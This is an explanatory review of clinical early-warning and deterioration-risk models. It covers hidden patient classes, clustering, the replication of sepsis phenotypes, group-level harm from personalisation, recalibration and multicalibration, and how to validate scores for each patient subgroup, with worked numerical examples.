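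The team trained this model on 4,936 patients and tested it on 1,155. They report an "AUC" of 0.47, against 0.25 for the Rothman Index, but they use the term for the area under a curve of PPV against sensitivity. A random ranking would score about 0.09 on this measure, the base rate, compared with 0.5 on an AUROC. At 50% sensitivity and a PPV of 35%, the alarms came 8 hours early on average.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2016) combined hidden states with Gaussian processes in *A Hidden Absorbing Semi-Markov Model for Informatively Censored Temporal Data*. In their model, a patient's chance of moving to another state depends on how long the patient has been in the current one. They argue for hidden states because doctors have no agreed measure of a ward patient's true condition. Existing severity scores are poor substitutes, since other measurements still help predict outcomes when a model already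 includes the score. Their model predicted deterioration 8 to 9 hours before admission to intensive care.

Alaa, Yoon and colleagues (2017), in *Individualized Risk Prognosis for Critical Care Patients*, returned to fixed classes but clustered patients on their admission data. They fitted separate Gaussian processes to each cluster, let epochs vary in length and used epochs for stable patients too. They excluded planned transfers to intensive care, which no early-warning score should have to predict. They used the Bayesian information criterion to choose four classes and 12 epochs.

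| Model (2017 comparison) | Area under PPV–sensitivity curve |
|---|---|
| New model, with classes and epochs | 0.45 |
| ForecastICU, the group's older model, with neither | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.36 |
| Rothman Index | 0.25 |
| MEWS | 0.18 |

ForecastICU outperformed the Rothman Index by 0.14, while classes and epochs together added only 0.06. This makes it more likely that most of the 2016 model's advantage over the index also came from something other than its classes.

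The group also found different numbers of classes in largely the same UCLA patients. It found four using five vital signs, six using the longer list of measurements, and four when it clustered on admission data. The number evidently depends on what the researchers measure and how they model it, so it would be a mistake to treat the six classes as natural kinds of patient.

All these models used records from one medical center over the same three years, so their results don't independently confirm one another. No outside team appears to have replicated the 2016 result at a different hospital.

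### Grouping patients first and predicting afterwards

A simpler approach is to sort patients into clusters and train an ordinary prediction model for each cluster. Barnes, Werner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Personalised Patient Risk Prediction Using Temporal Hospital Data Trajectories* for 6,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American intensive care stays. They compared patients' vital signs over time with a method that stretches or compresses one series to match another, so two patients who follow the same course at different speeds can end up in the same cluster.

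The team found six clusters and trained a model for each to predict death in hospital. They reported F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity in a single number.

| | Patients | Died in hospital | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no clusters | 6,000 | – | 0.824 | 0.945 |
| Cluster 0 | 3,955 | 6.3% | 0.883 | 0.962 |
| Cluster 1 | 308 | 26.0% | 0.829 | 0.909 |
| Cluster 2 | 284 | 58.0% | 0.844 | 0.914 |
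| Cluster 3 | 620 | 4.8% | 0.821 | 0.909 |
| Cluster 4 | 345 | 7.8% | 0.848 | 0.923 |
| Cluster 5 | 250 | 18.0% | 0.864 | 0.918 |

Five of the six cluster models had a higher F1 than the single model, and five had a lower AUROC. Barnes and colleagues take the higher F1 as a sign that clustering improves prediction, but neither result shows whether it does, because the models were tested on different patients. AUROC tends to fall when patients' risks are more alike, as they are within a cluster. F1 depends on the death rate. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 for predicting death of 0.59 if 10% of patients die and 0.85 if 58% do. To show a benefit, the team would have to compare the single model with each cluster's own model on that cluster's patients.

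The main analysis also used information that staff would not have at the bedside, such as the total length of stay. When the researchers clustered patients using only their first four hours of data, most were assigned to the same cluster as before. This is encouraging for early use, but it does not show whether the clusters help.

Clusters of ward patients can be much less meaningful than they look. *Identification, explanation and clinical evaluation of hospital patient subtypes* (Werner, Clark and colleagues, 2023) grouped 95,825 admissions to a Bristol hospital by six vital signs from the first 24 hours.

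| Cluster | Admissions | Mean oxygen saturation (standard deviation) | Reduced consciousness | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 453 | 95.72% (3.13) | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 8,713 | 100.00% (0.02) | 0.18% | 2% |
| 2 | 61,022 | 95.53% (2.02) | 0.12% | 4% |
| 3 | 10,080 | 99.00% (0) | 0.06% | 1% |
| 4 | 15,557 | 98.00% (0.09) | 0.03% | 1% |

Cluster 0 consists of patients with reduced consciousness, whom any nurse would recognise as seriously ill. Clusters 1, 3 and 4 are essentially patients with oximeter readings of 100%, 99% and 98% respectively, none of which scores any points on NEWS. Oximeters display whole numbers, so the data bunch at each value. The clustering method looks for dense regions and probably found these bunches.

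Two clinicians reviewed ten patients from each cluster and could describe some differences between the clusters. In all but one cluster, they also found patients who did not fit. They later said that the choice of sample patients had strongly influenced their descriptions. A clinician's plausible description of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that the cluster is medically real.

### Better predictions from looser classes

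The more recent *Let the Experts Speak* (Morrill, Puli and colleagues, 2025) tests more cleanly what groups contribute in mixtures of experts, the family of models that includes the UCLA score. It compares neural networks with the same number of parameters, so that none could perform better just by being larger. "Fixed" experts give every patient in a group the same predicted course, "adjustable" experts shift that course to suit the patient, and "personalised" experts produce a new course for each patient.

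The researchers used SUPPORT2, a dataset of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients, and intensive care records from 40,336 patients, of whom 2,932 developed sepsis. Neither analysis tested ward alarms; the sepsis task, for example, was to work out when sepsis had begun, using data from the first 100 hours of a stay. Concordance in the table is a version of AUROC for the timing of events, and calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

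| Model | SUPPORT2: concordance | SUPPORT2: calibration error | Sepsis: concordance | Sepsis: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.799 | 0.057 | 0.884 | 0.017 |
| Fixed experts | 0.798 | 0.054 | 0.871 | 0.011 |
| Adjustable experts | 0.798 | 0.048 | 0.890 | 0.009 |
| Personalised experts | 0.808 | 0.048 | 0.898 | 0.005 |

Personalised experts did best, but they improved concordance by only about 0.01. Fixed experts ranked patients slightly worse than a model without groups. They ranked patients better only on an artificial dataset that the researchers had built with ten distinct groups. Real patients don't seem to fall into such distinct groups, so a model predicts better when its prediction for a patient can differ from the group's.

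That freedom makes the groups harder to interpret. When Morrill and colleagues retrained the personalised model from different random starting points, the groupings agreed only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.36. This index is 1 if two groupings match perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. One of the eight groups contained just three of the 911 test patients. A doctor who explained a patient's risk by comparing her to others in her group might have to name different patients after the next retraining.

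### Whether the same classes appear in other hospitals

If hidden classes reflect real differences between patients, researchers elsewhere should be able to find them again. The best test so far concerns the four classes of sepsis patient that the American SENECA study described in 2019, which raised hopes of tailoring treatment to each class. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) repeated SENECA's method as closely as they could on 48,246 emergency admissions in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo.

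The classes found at each European site matched the American ones poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.21 in Stockholm, 0.26 in Oxford and 0.27 in Oslo. The European classes did not always match each other well either. When the team sorted Stockholm's patients by the Oxford classes, the index was 0.57, but it was only 0.32 with the Oslo classes.

The researchers also assigned their patients to the original American classes and counted deaths in hospital within 28 days.

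| Class | SENECA | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Beta | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| Gamma | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Delta | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |

Alpha patients had the lowest death rate and delta patients the highest at every site, so the classes still carried some information about risk. But a score that used the American base rates would understate an alpha patient's risk fivefold in Oslo and put beta and gamma in the wrong order in both Oxford and Oslo.

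Several things could explain the mismatch. In the SENECA data, 21 of 29 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, so the original classes depended heavily on estimated values. Patients may also reach hospital at different stages of illness in different countries. Yoon and colleagues looked for four classes, as SENECA had, but another number might have fit their patients better.

Classes can be unstable even within one dataset. *Identification and validation of early vital sign trajectory subphenotypes for risk stratification* grouped patients with sepsis and liver injury by the course of their vital signs. When the researchers repeated the clustering on resampled data, the four-class solution, which they call exploratory, had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.47, compared with 0.78 for two classes.

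Other studies report more success, but most used an easier test. *Derivation and validation of generalized sepsis-induced acute respiratory failure phenotypes* trained a classifier to recognise its four classes and applied it at a second hospital. The patients assigned to each class had mostly similar features at both hospitals. This is expected, because a classifier that selects patients with low blood pressure will find a group with low blood pressure at any hospital. It does not show that a new search for classes at the second hospital would have produced the same four.

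*Identification of vital sign trajectory phenotypes and treatment response heterogeneity* used a similar test on intensive care patients with stroke, matching new patients to the original classes by their vital-sign curves. Its results are more useful because the classes also predicted outcomes. In an American database of 3,175 patients, death rates in the three classes were 23.6%, 11.8% and 7.0%, and the classes ranked in the same order as in the original data. However, the most common class in the American database was not the most common among 776 Chinese patients.

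*Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data* sorted patients into 48 clusters, and in 11 of them most patients had sepsis. In an external group, sepsis patients were again the majority in nine of those 11 clusters and made up 48.5% and 48.7% of the other two. This supports using the clusters to identify a known illness, a more modest goal than discovering new kinds of patient.

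Researchers have also repeated the whole search and found the classes again. *Identifying early blood glucose trajectories in sepsis linked to distinct long-term outcomes* found the same five simple patterns of blood glucose, such as "low-stable" and "high-decreasing", in 10,874 patients from another database. Five patterns in one measurement are probably easier to recover than four classes defined by 29 variables. In *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, two clustering methods produced closely matching sets of three classes. But both methods used the same patients, so their agreement mainly shows that the choice of algorithm mattered little.

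Simple classes built from a few measurements are therefore more likely to recur than complex ones. The UCLA model is complex, with six classes, ten correlated measurements and curves that change over time. It would also be hard to transfer to a new hospital, because the patient's floor was the second-strongest predictor of class membership and another hospital's floors will house a different mix of patients. The new hospital's staff would have to refit at least that part of the model, and if they reran the whole search for classes, they might not get the same six.

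## When group information makes predictions worse, and how to correct a shared model instead

Adding information about a patient's group can lower a model's overall error while raising its error for some groups, even though the model could ignore a useless group label.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) give an example in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They trained two models on data from 1,152 people to detect obstructive sleep apnoea, in which a blocked airway repeatedly interrupts breathing during sleep. The personalised model used sex and age group, and the generic model did not.

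| Group | People | Error, generic | Error, personalised | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30–60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30–60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

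The losses amount to about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, so the table shows that such harm can happen but doesn't show that it is large. These errors were also measured on the training data. In the team's main experiments, a personalised model of the same kind misclassified 34.2% of test patients, 1 percentage point more than the generic model, and no group gained.

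### Why some groups lose

One reason group information can make predictions worse is that the group has too few patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 transplant patients whose true base rate of deterioration is 5%. On average, 10 of them would deteriorate, but by chance the number could easily be 6 or 15. A model fitted to these patients alone might therefore estimate their base rate at 3% or 7.5%, when a shared score's estimate could have been closer to 5%.

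Another cause is that many models add up the effects of different labels. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which 25 young men and 25 old women all have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. An additive model must give points for being young to flag the young men, and points for being female to flag the old women. Young women then get both sets of points, so the model wrongly flags all 24. A generic model that flagged nobody would make 50 errors, but none among the young women.

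IEWS adds points for age and sex in this way, so it cannot represent a difference between men and women that changes with age. Extra points for a group also leave the weight of each vital sign unchanged. In the Dutch emergency departments, abnormal vital signs predicted death less strongly in patients over 80 than in younger patients. Adding the same number of points to every older patient's score would not correct that.

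Developers can also cause harm by choosing the model with the lowest overall error. Suppose a score misclassifies 90 of 900 patients in group A and 10 of 100 in group B. Adding one blood test would change these numbers to 70 and 15, while adding another instead would change them to 85 and 6. The developers would choose the first test because it leaves 85 errors in total rather than 91, but it would increase group B's errors from 10 to 15.

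### Two conditions for using group information

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that a personalised model should meet two conditions in every group:

- **Rationality:** the group's error is no higher than it would be under the generic model. In other words, the gain from personalisation is zero or more.
- **Envy-freeness:** the group's error is no higher than it would be if the model treated its members as belonging to any other group.

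To check rationality, developers need to train only one extra model, the generic one. To check envy-freeness, they can run each group's patients through the personalised model again with another group's label. If older men got better predictions when labelled as older women, the model would not have tailored its predictions to older men.

The result of the rationality test can depend on how developers measure error. In patients with documented hypercapnic failure, for example, the second oxygen scale in NEWS2 passes on false alarms but fails on missed deaths and AUROC.

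The team tested the conditions on six clinical datasets, using logistic regression with a separate term for each label, a common way to build clinical models. At least one group was significantly worse off in four datasets by error rate and in five by AUROC or calibration, though the paper's detailed results give slightly different counts. Chance may explain some of these failures, because the team tested four to six groups per dataset at a 10% significance level. Without a correction for multiple tests, a model that neither helped nor harmed any group could fail the rationality test in a third to a half of datasets.

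No method of adding group information was safe in every case. Training a separate model for each group in the sleep apnoea data cut test error by 7 points overall but raised it by 7.8 points in one group. In an intensive care dataset, giving each combination of age and sex its own term removed a failure for older men but created one for older women. Developers therefore have to check each model, but the data may not be enough to show that every group gains. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* examines when they are.

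### Race as an input

Suriyakumar and colleagues also predicted death in 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis. Adding sex and race to the model lowered its overall test error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%. But error rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category, and both groups had statistically significant failures. Error for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

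The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because the paper's text and table give different ranges. The model also misclassified 55.5% of Black women, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though adding group information had lowered their error by 3.5 points. A separate model for Black women cut their error by more than 30 points, but the whole test set contained only about 413 patients, so this result is probably based on very few women.

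The main argument for using race is that patients of different races with the same readings may have different risks. If the model has no other input that explains the difference, leaving race out will make its predictions too high for some groups and too low for others. For example, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that earlier British heart-risk tools came largely from populations less diverse than today's patients, and that their calibration varied between White European, South Asian and Black British people. The newer QRISK3 and QR4 include ethnicity and deprivation.

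Race often stands in for something else, such as poverty or poor access to care, which is one argument against using it in a model. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that the model can then make differences in health look like fixed facts about a group, which draws attention away from their causes. Broad categories also hide variation, as Movva and colleagues found in Boston. And if one group has less access to intensive care, a model trained to predict transfers there may give that group's patients lower risk scores.

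American medicine has recently removed race from several formulas. An older equation for kidney function gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than other patients with the same blood result, which could make their kidney disease look milder. In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a replacement without race. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced heart-risk equations that omit race. The previous equations had separate versions for Black and white patients. The British heart-risk tool still includes ethnicity.

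The case for adding race to ward scores looks weak. Byrd and colleagues found that Epic's Deterioration Index did not generally perform worse for Black patients. Pulse oximeters have a documented bias, but race would be a crude way to correct it. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race only if there is evidence that it improves predictions. Hospitals would still need to record race to check whether a score works equally well across racial groups.

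### Recalibrating within groups

A hospital can instead keep one shared model and correct its predictions afterwards. The usual method, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to a group's past outcomes:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Changing *a* raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, while changing *b* spreads the predictions out or draws them together.

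For example, the Dutch patients over 80 had twice the odds of death that NEWS implied, and those under 65 had 0.4 times. If the predicted risk is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, doubling the odds raises the risk to 9.5%, and multiplying them by 0.4 lowers it to 2.1%. This correction changes only *a*. Because abnormal vital signs were weaker evidence in the over-80s, a full recalibration would also reduce *b* for them.

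Recalibration still uses group labels, so the arguments about race apply to it too. But it needs much less data than a separate model because it estimates only two numbers per group. If *b* is positive, it also keeps patients within a group in the same order, which makes its effects easier to predict.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* tested recalibration on a model in use at a New York health system. Adjusting both *a* and *b* generally worked better than adjusting *a* alone, and it improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups.

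Stanford researchers compared recalibrating a model within each group against making its error rates similar across groups. Recalibration agreed better with treatment guidelines, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. This is to be expected when guidelines recommend treatment above a certain level of risk, because a model generally has to misstate some patients' risks to equalise error rates between groups with different base rates.

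A hospital should find out why a group's predictions are poorly calibrated before correcting them, as Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues argue in *Against reflexive recalibration*. Recalibrating to recorded transfers, for instance, would build any unequal access to intensive care into the predictions.

### Multicalibration, step by step

Many patients belong to several groups, so recalibrating a model by specialty can undo an earlier correction by age. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a method called multicalibration for overlapping groups. A model is multicalibrated if its predictions are within a tolerance, α, of the true risk in every group on a chosen list, at every level of predicted risk. The formal definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group.

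The list should include groups within groups. A model could give every surgical patient the average surgical risk and be perfectly calibrated for surgery as a whole, but it would not help find the sickest surgical patients. If the list also includes older surgical patients and those with abnormal blood tests, the model has to distinguish among surgical patients.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the shared model's predictions. (The original version starts by giving everyone a risk of 50%.)
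2. Sort the predictions into narrow bands.
3. For each group, compare the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who deteriorated, skipping bands with too few patients.
4. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the group's predictions in that band by the size of the gap.
5. Repeat the checks until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

In an invented example, a shared model gives each of 2,000 patients a 10% risk. The hospital's list contains two groups, patients over 80 and surgical patients, and the tolerance is 1 percentage point.

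| Patients | Deteriorated | Initial prediction | After correcting over-80s | After correcting surgical patients | After rechecking over-80s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80, surgical | 22 of 100 (22%) | 10% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Over 80, medical | 42 of 300 (14%) | 10% | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| 80 or under, surgical | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80 or under, medical | 130 of 1,300 (10%) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

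Of the 400 patients over 80, 64 (16%) deteriorated, so the algorithm raises their predictions from 10% to 16%. It then checks the surgical patients. Those with a prediction of 10% need no correction, but 22% of those now at 16% deteriorated, so it raises their predictions to 22%. When it returns to the patients over 80, it finds that 14% of those still at 16% deteriorated, so it lowers their predictions to 14%. The algorithm has found the extra risk among older surgical patients even though the hospital never listed them as a group.

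Each correction reduces the squared error between the predictions and the true risks, so the process has to end. However, checking the same records many times could make the algorithm fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this danger by limiting what the algorithm learns from the data. It submits a prediction and receives a new estimate only if that prediction is far enough off.

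They also prove that multicalibration raises the average squared error by less than 6α, but this guarantee is weak for rare events. With α at 1 percentage point, it allows an increase of up to 0.06, whereas giving every patient in Covino and colleagues' study of the over-80s the same risk would produce an average squared error (Brier score) of only 0.0238.

A tolerance of 1 percentage point would also let a model predict a 1% risk for patients whose true risk was 2%. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of patients required in theory by about 45. Adding more groups to the list increases that number much less, as long as each group is large enough.

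### Clinical tests of multicalibration

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested multicalibration on Boston data from 160,016 adult emergency visits and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. The models predicted admission rather than deterioration. The team corrected for race, ethnicity and gender, separately or in combination, and measured the average calibration error across the combined groups.

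| | Adult emergency department | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each characteristic separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of characteristics | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combinations reduced the error by 22% in adults and 28% in children, while overall AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The remaining error in adults was 6.5 percentage points, above the algorithm's tolerance of 1 point, so meeting the tolerance on past patients evidently does not guarantee meeting it on new ones.

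The benefit for the smallest groups is less certain. Among American Indian and Alaska Native men, who made up 0.1% of adult visits, calibration error was 0.119 (95% confidence interval 0.060–0.163) with separate corrections and 0.097 (0.033–0.159) with combined ones. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but it comes from 100 random splits of the same records, which are not independent tests.

Larger studies can avoid very small groups. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study by Barda and colleagues that recalibrated a heart-risk score in 1,021,041 people and a fracture-risk score in 1,116,324. The groups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members. Even the 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic failure in Oxford and Portsmouth would fall below that minimum. Barda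 and colleagues tested the corrected scores only within the health organisation that supplied the data.

Multicalibration can also use published statistics. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used them to adjust an existing model to match reported death rates by age and sex, because no suitable individual patient records were available early in the pandemic. It left out planned adjustments for groups with particular chronic illnesses because the published data were judged not reliable enough.

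Some researchers use a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction to be right in each group but not at every level of risk. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) note that multiaccuracy had already improved subgroup calibration in medical models. They set out to test whether it still helps when patients or practices change, which only theory had suggested until then.

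### Borrowing strength for small groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between ignoring a small group's data and trusting them completely. It combines the group's own rate with the rate among all patients:

pooled rate = *w* × group rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of patients in the group, and *k* sets how strongly the method pulls the estimate towards the overall rate. Statisticians can estimate *k* from how much the groups' true rates differ. If the overall rate is 5% and the groups' true rates typically differ from it by 1.25 percentage points, *k* is about 300. If the groups vary more, *k* is smaller and each group's own data count for more.

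Suppose 9% of a group's patients deteriorated:

| Patients in the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 8.1% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 8.8% |

The same method can pull a group's recalibration terms, *a* and *b*, towards the values for all patients. It reduces error on average across many groups, but can increase it for a small group that really is unusual. If the true rate among the 200 patients is 9%, the pooled estimate of 6.6% understates their risk, and the group has too little data to show this.

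Multicalibration usually handles small groups more bluntly, by ignoring those below a minimum size. Lett and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1% of patients. In a separate experiment with a different training method, they compared a size limit with using prior assumptions about each group's outcomes, which is similar to partial pooling. The choice made no significant difference, so there is little direct evidence that pooling would improve a deterioration score.

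### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also train a model to reduce the error in whichever group has the highest, rather than minimising only the overall error. By that standard, a model that misses 15% of cases in a large group and 20% in a small one is better than a model that misses 10% and 30%. This has an advantage over requiring equal error rates, which a model could meet by getting worse for the groups it served well.

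Lett and colleagues trained models to lower the highest missed-case rate of any group while keeping overall accuracy high. The average missed-case rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% in adults and from 10.8% to 10.2% in children.

In the children's data, PPV fell at thresholds that detected fewer than half of cases. This could matter on wards because a NEWS threshold of 7 also detected fewer than half of events in Portsmouth.

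The method could also focus on the wrong group. If each of ten small groups has only a few deteriorations, one may have the highest missed-case rate by chance. Or its patients may deteriorate without warning signs, in which case the model could raise many more alarms and still catch few extra cases.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Suppose 10 of 100 patients in a group deteriorate, and a score does not distinguish them from the other 90. Recalibration would give all 100 a risk of 10%. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but staff who act only at a risk of 20% or higher would miss all 10.

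Groups can differ in how well a model ranks their patients. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but it ranged from 0.86 in Black patients and in those over 75 to 0.97 in Hispanic patients. The model did significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, while the difference between Hispanic and White patients could be due to chance. Recalibrating the model within each group would not change that group's AUROC.

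Better ranking requires better information, such as trends, blood tests or more accurate measurements. In 2023, researchers reported how much extra inputs improved a deterioration model at Salford Royal Hospital in Manchester. They used 118,886 emergency admissions, of which 2.4% were followed by death or critical care within 24 hours. They trained the model on the earlier two-thirds of the records and tested it on the rest.

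At the same sensitivity as a NEWS2 of 5 or more (39.6%), the full model had a PPV of 63.8%, compared with 18.1% for NEWS2. At a sensitivity of 87%, it raised 21% fewer alarms a day. Much of the improvement came from records of triage decisions and the services patients used. For example, the model predicted a lower risk for a patient if staff had chosen same-day care. Some of its accuracy therefore came from decisions clinicians had already made, which makes it less useful as a check on their judgement.

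The Salford researchers tested their models for unequal treatment by age and sex, although they did not train them to be fair. They measured whether differences in predictions between groups were larger than the differences in outcomes. A model using only vital signs exaggerated the differences between age groups, while models with more inputs largely avoided this and did better than NEWS2. This measure does not show whether a predicted risk of 20% means the same at age 30 as at age 85. Another of the team's measures treats a false alarm as better for the patient than a correct prediction, which makes little sense on a busy ward.

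Old age also lowered the model's predicted risk. The researchers suspected that this was misleading and suggested that it arose because patients aged 80 or over had the lowest rate of events within 24 hours. If doctors had judged critical care unsuitable for some of these patients, the low rate may have reflected limits on treatment rather than good health. Recalibrating the model on the same records would not correct that error.

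## Testing a score group by group before use

A recalibrated score can fit past records well and still fail on new patients. A hospital should test it on each group separately before staff rely on it. The best test is external validation, which uses patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data.

In an invented example, researchers test a score on 10,000 admissions, 5% of them from one group. The deterioration rate is 4% both in that group and overall. The score raises at most one alarm per patient. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

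| | All patients | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10,000 | 500 |
| Average predicted risk | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Observed risk | 4.0% (3.6–4.4%) | 4.0% (2.6–6.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 280 of 400, or 70% (65–74%) | 12 of 20, or 60% (39–78%) |
| PPV | 280 of 1,240, or 23% (20–25%) | 12 of 60, or 20% (12–32%) |
| False alarms per true alarm | 3.4 (3.0–3.9) | 4.0 (2.1–7.5) |
| Median warning time | 9 hours (8–10) | 6 hours (2–14) |

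The group accounts for only 20 of the 400 deteriorations. If the score had missed all 20, overall sensitivity would still have been 67%, which is inside the interval for all patients. Overall sensitivity is therefore almost useless for judging how well the score works in a group this small.

### Figures to report for each group

The score predicted an average risk of 3% for the group, and 4% of the group's patients deteriorated. The true rate could be as low as 2.6%, in which case the score slightly overstates the group's risk, or as high as 6.1%, about twice the prediction. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too low for the sickest patients and too high for everyone else, so a validation should compare predicted and observed risk at several levels of predicted risk.

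Researchers should calculate sensitivity and PPV at the alarm threshold that staff will use. The number of false alarms per true alarm gives the same information as PPV and is easier for a ward manager to picture. If a ward will accept four false alarms for each true one, the group's result of 4.0 looks just acceptable, but the interval runs from about two to more than seven.

Median warning time depends on how researchers treat missed events. Edelson and colleagues counted them as zero hours in the Yale comparison. The table above leaves them out, which gives a longer median. With only 12 events caught, the confidence interval for the group's median runs from the third-shortest warning to the third-longest.

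*FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) describes software for auditing early-warning systems, tried on intensive care data. One of its measures is the share of events caught, rather than the share of observations flagged. If staff observe a patient six times in the day before a cardiac arrest and the score flags only the last observation, this measure counts the event as caught even though the score flagged only one observation in six.

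Another measure recalculates PPV as if every group had the same base rate. In the earlier three-group example, this would lower group C's PPV from 57% to 33%, the same as group A's. Staff must still respond to the false alarms that actually occur, so a validation should also report the unadjusted PPV.

The software estimates uncertainty by drawing 100 random resamples of whole patients, which is sensible because repeated observations of one person resemble each other. But it then compares a group's 100 results with everyone else's as if they were independent observations. Drawing 1,000 resamples would make the same small difference look more significant without adding any patients. The software's intervals are therefore more trustworthy than its list of groups that are "significantly worse off".

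### What past validations left out

*Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) reviewed 95 articles and rated every one at high risk of bias. Of the 95, 84 tested an existing score on new data. Most of these measured how well the score ranked patients, but fewer than one in five checked calibration and none calculated net benefit.

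Several other faults would make results for individual groups unreliable:

- **Poor description of patients.** In 33 of the 84 articles, the researchers left out basic facts such as average age or the number of patients who had an event.
- **One observation per patient.** Researchers used a single set of observations in 55 articles, usually the first. This is closer to a test of triage than of repeated scoring on a ward.
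- **Discarded records.** The commonest way to handle missing data was to drop incomplete records. If one group's records are incomplete more often, this removes more of that group from the test.
- **Home advantage.** In 18 articles, researchers tested an older score on the data they had used to build a new one, which favours the new score in any comparison.

Many of the studies were also too small. Among those that reported the number of patients with an event, the median was 126, and a quarter had fewer than 35. In a study with 126 events, a group making up 5% of patients would have about six.

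Chester-Jones, Kirtley and colleagues (2025), a team overlapping with the previous one, found similar problems in maternity care. Their newer appraisal, *Maternal early warning scores shown to be methodologically weak*, rated 11 of 15 validations at high risk of bias. Only one validation assessed calibration, six reported ethnicity, and few examined any subgroups, although Black women in Britain and the United States are three times as likely as white women to die during pregnancy or the six weeks after it. None reported how many events occurred at each stage of pregnancy.

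More recent reviews of general scores suggest that reporting is still inconsistent. Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues (2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews in *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* and found that thresholds and outcomes varied widely. Several of those reviews included calls for validation in older adults and other high-risk groups. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (2026) covers 43 electronic systems and describes inconsistent performance measures and time horizons, as well as poor reporting of system failures.

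### How many patients a group needs

For sensitivity, the number of deteriorating patients matters, and the number of admissions matters only because it supplies them. A 95% interval extends roughly this far on either side of the observed value:

1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

Here *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of deteriorating patients. If *p* is 60%, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05², or about 369 deteriorating patients. The table shows how many admissions a hospital would need if, as before, the group makes up 5% of them and has a base rate of 4%.

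| Events in the group | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 60% | Total admissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50–69% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 53–67% | 100,000 |
| 369 | 55–65% | 184,500 |

Other measures need fewer patients. The group has 480 stable patients, enough to estimate its 10% false alarm rate to within a range of 8% to 13%. Large calibration errors can also show up in small groups. Among 500 patients with a predicted risk of 4%, researchers would probably notice if the score understated the odds twofold, as NEWS did for Dutch patients over 80. They would probably miss the error if the true risk were 5%.

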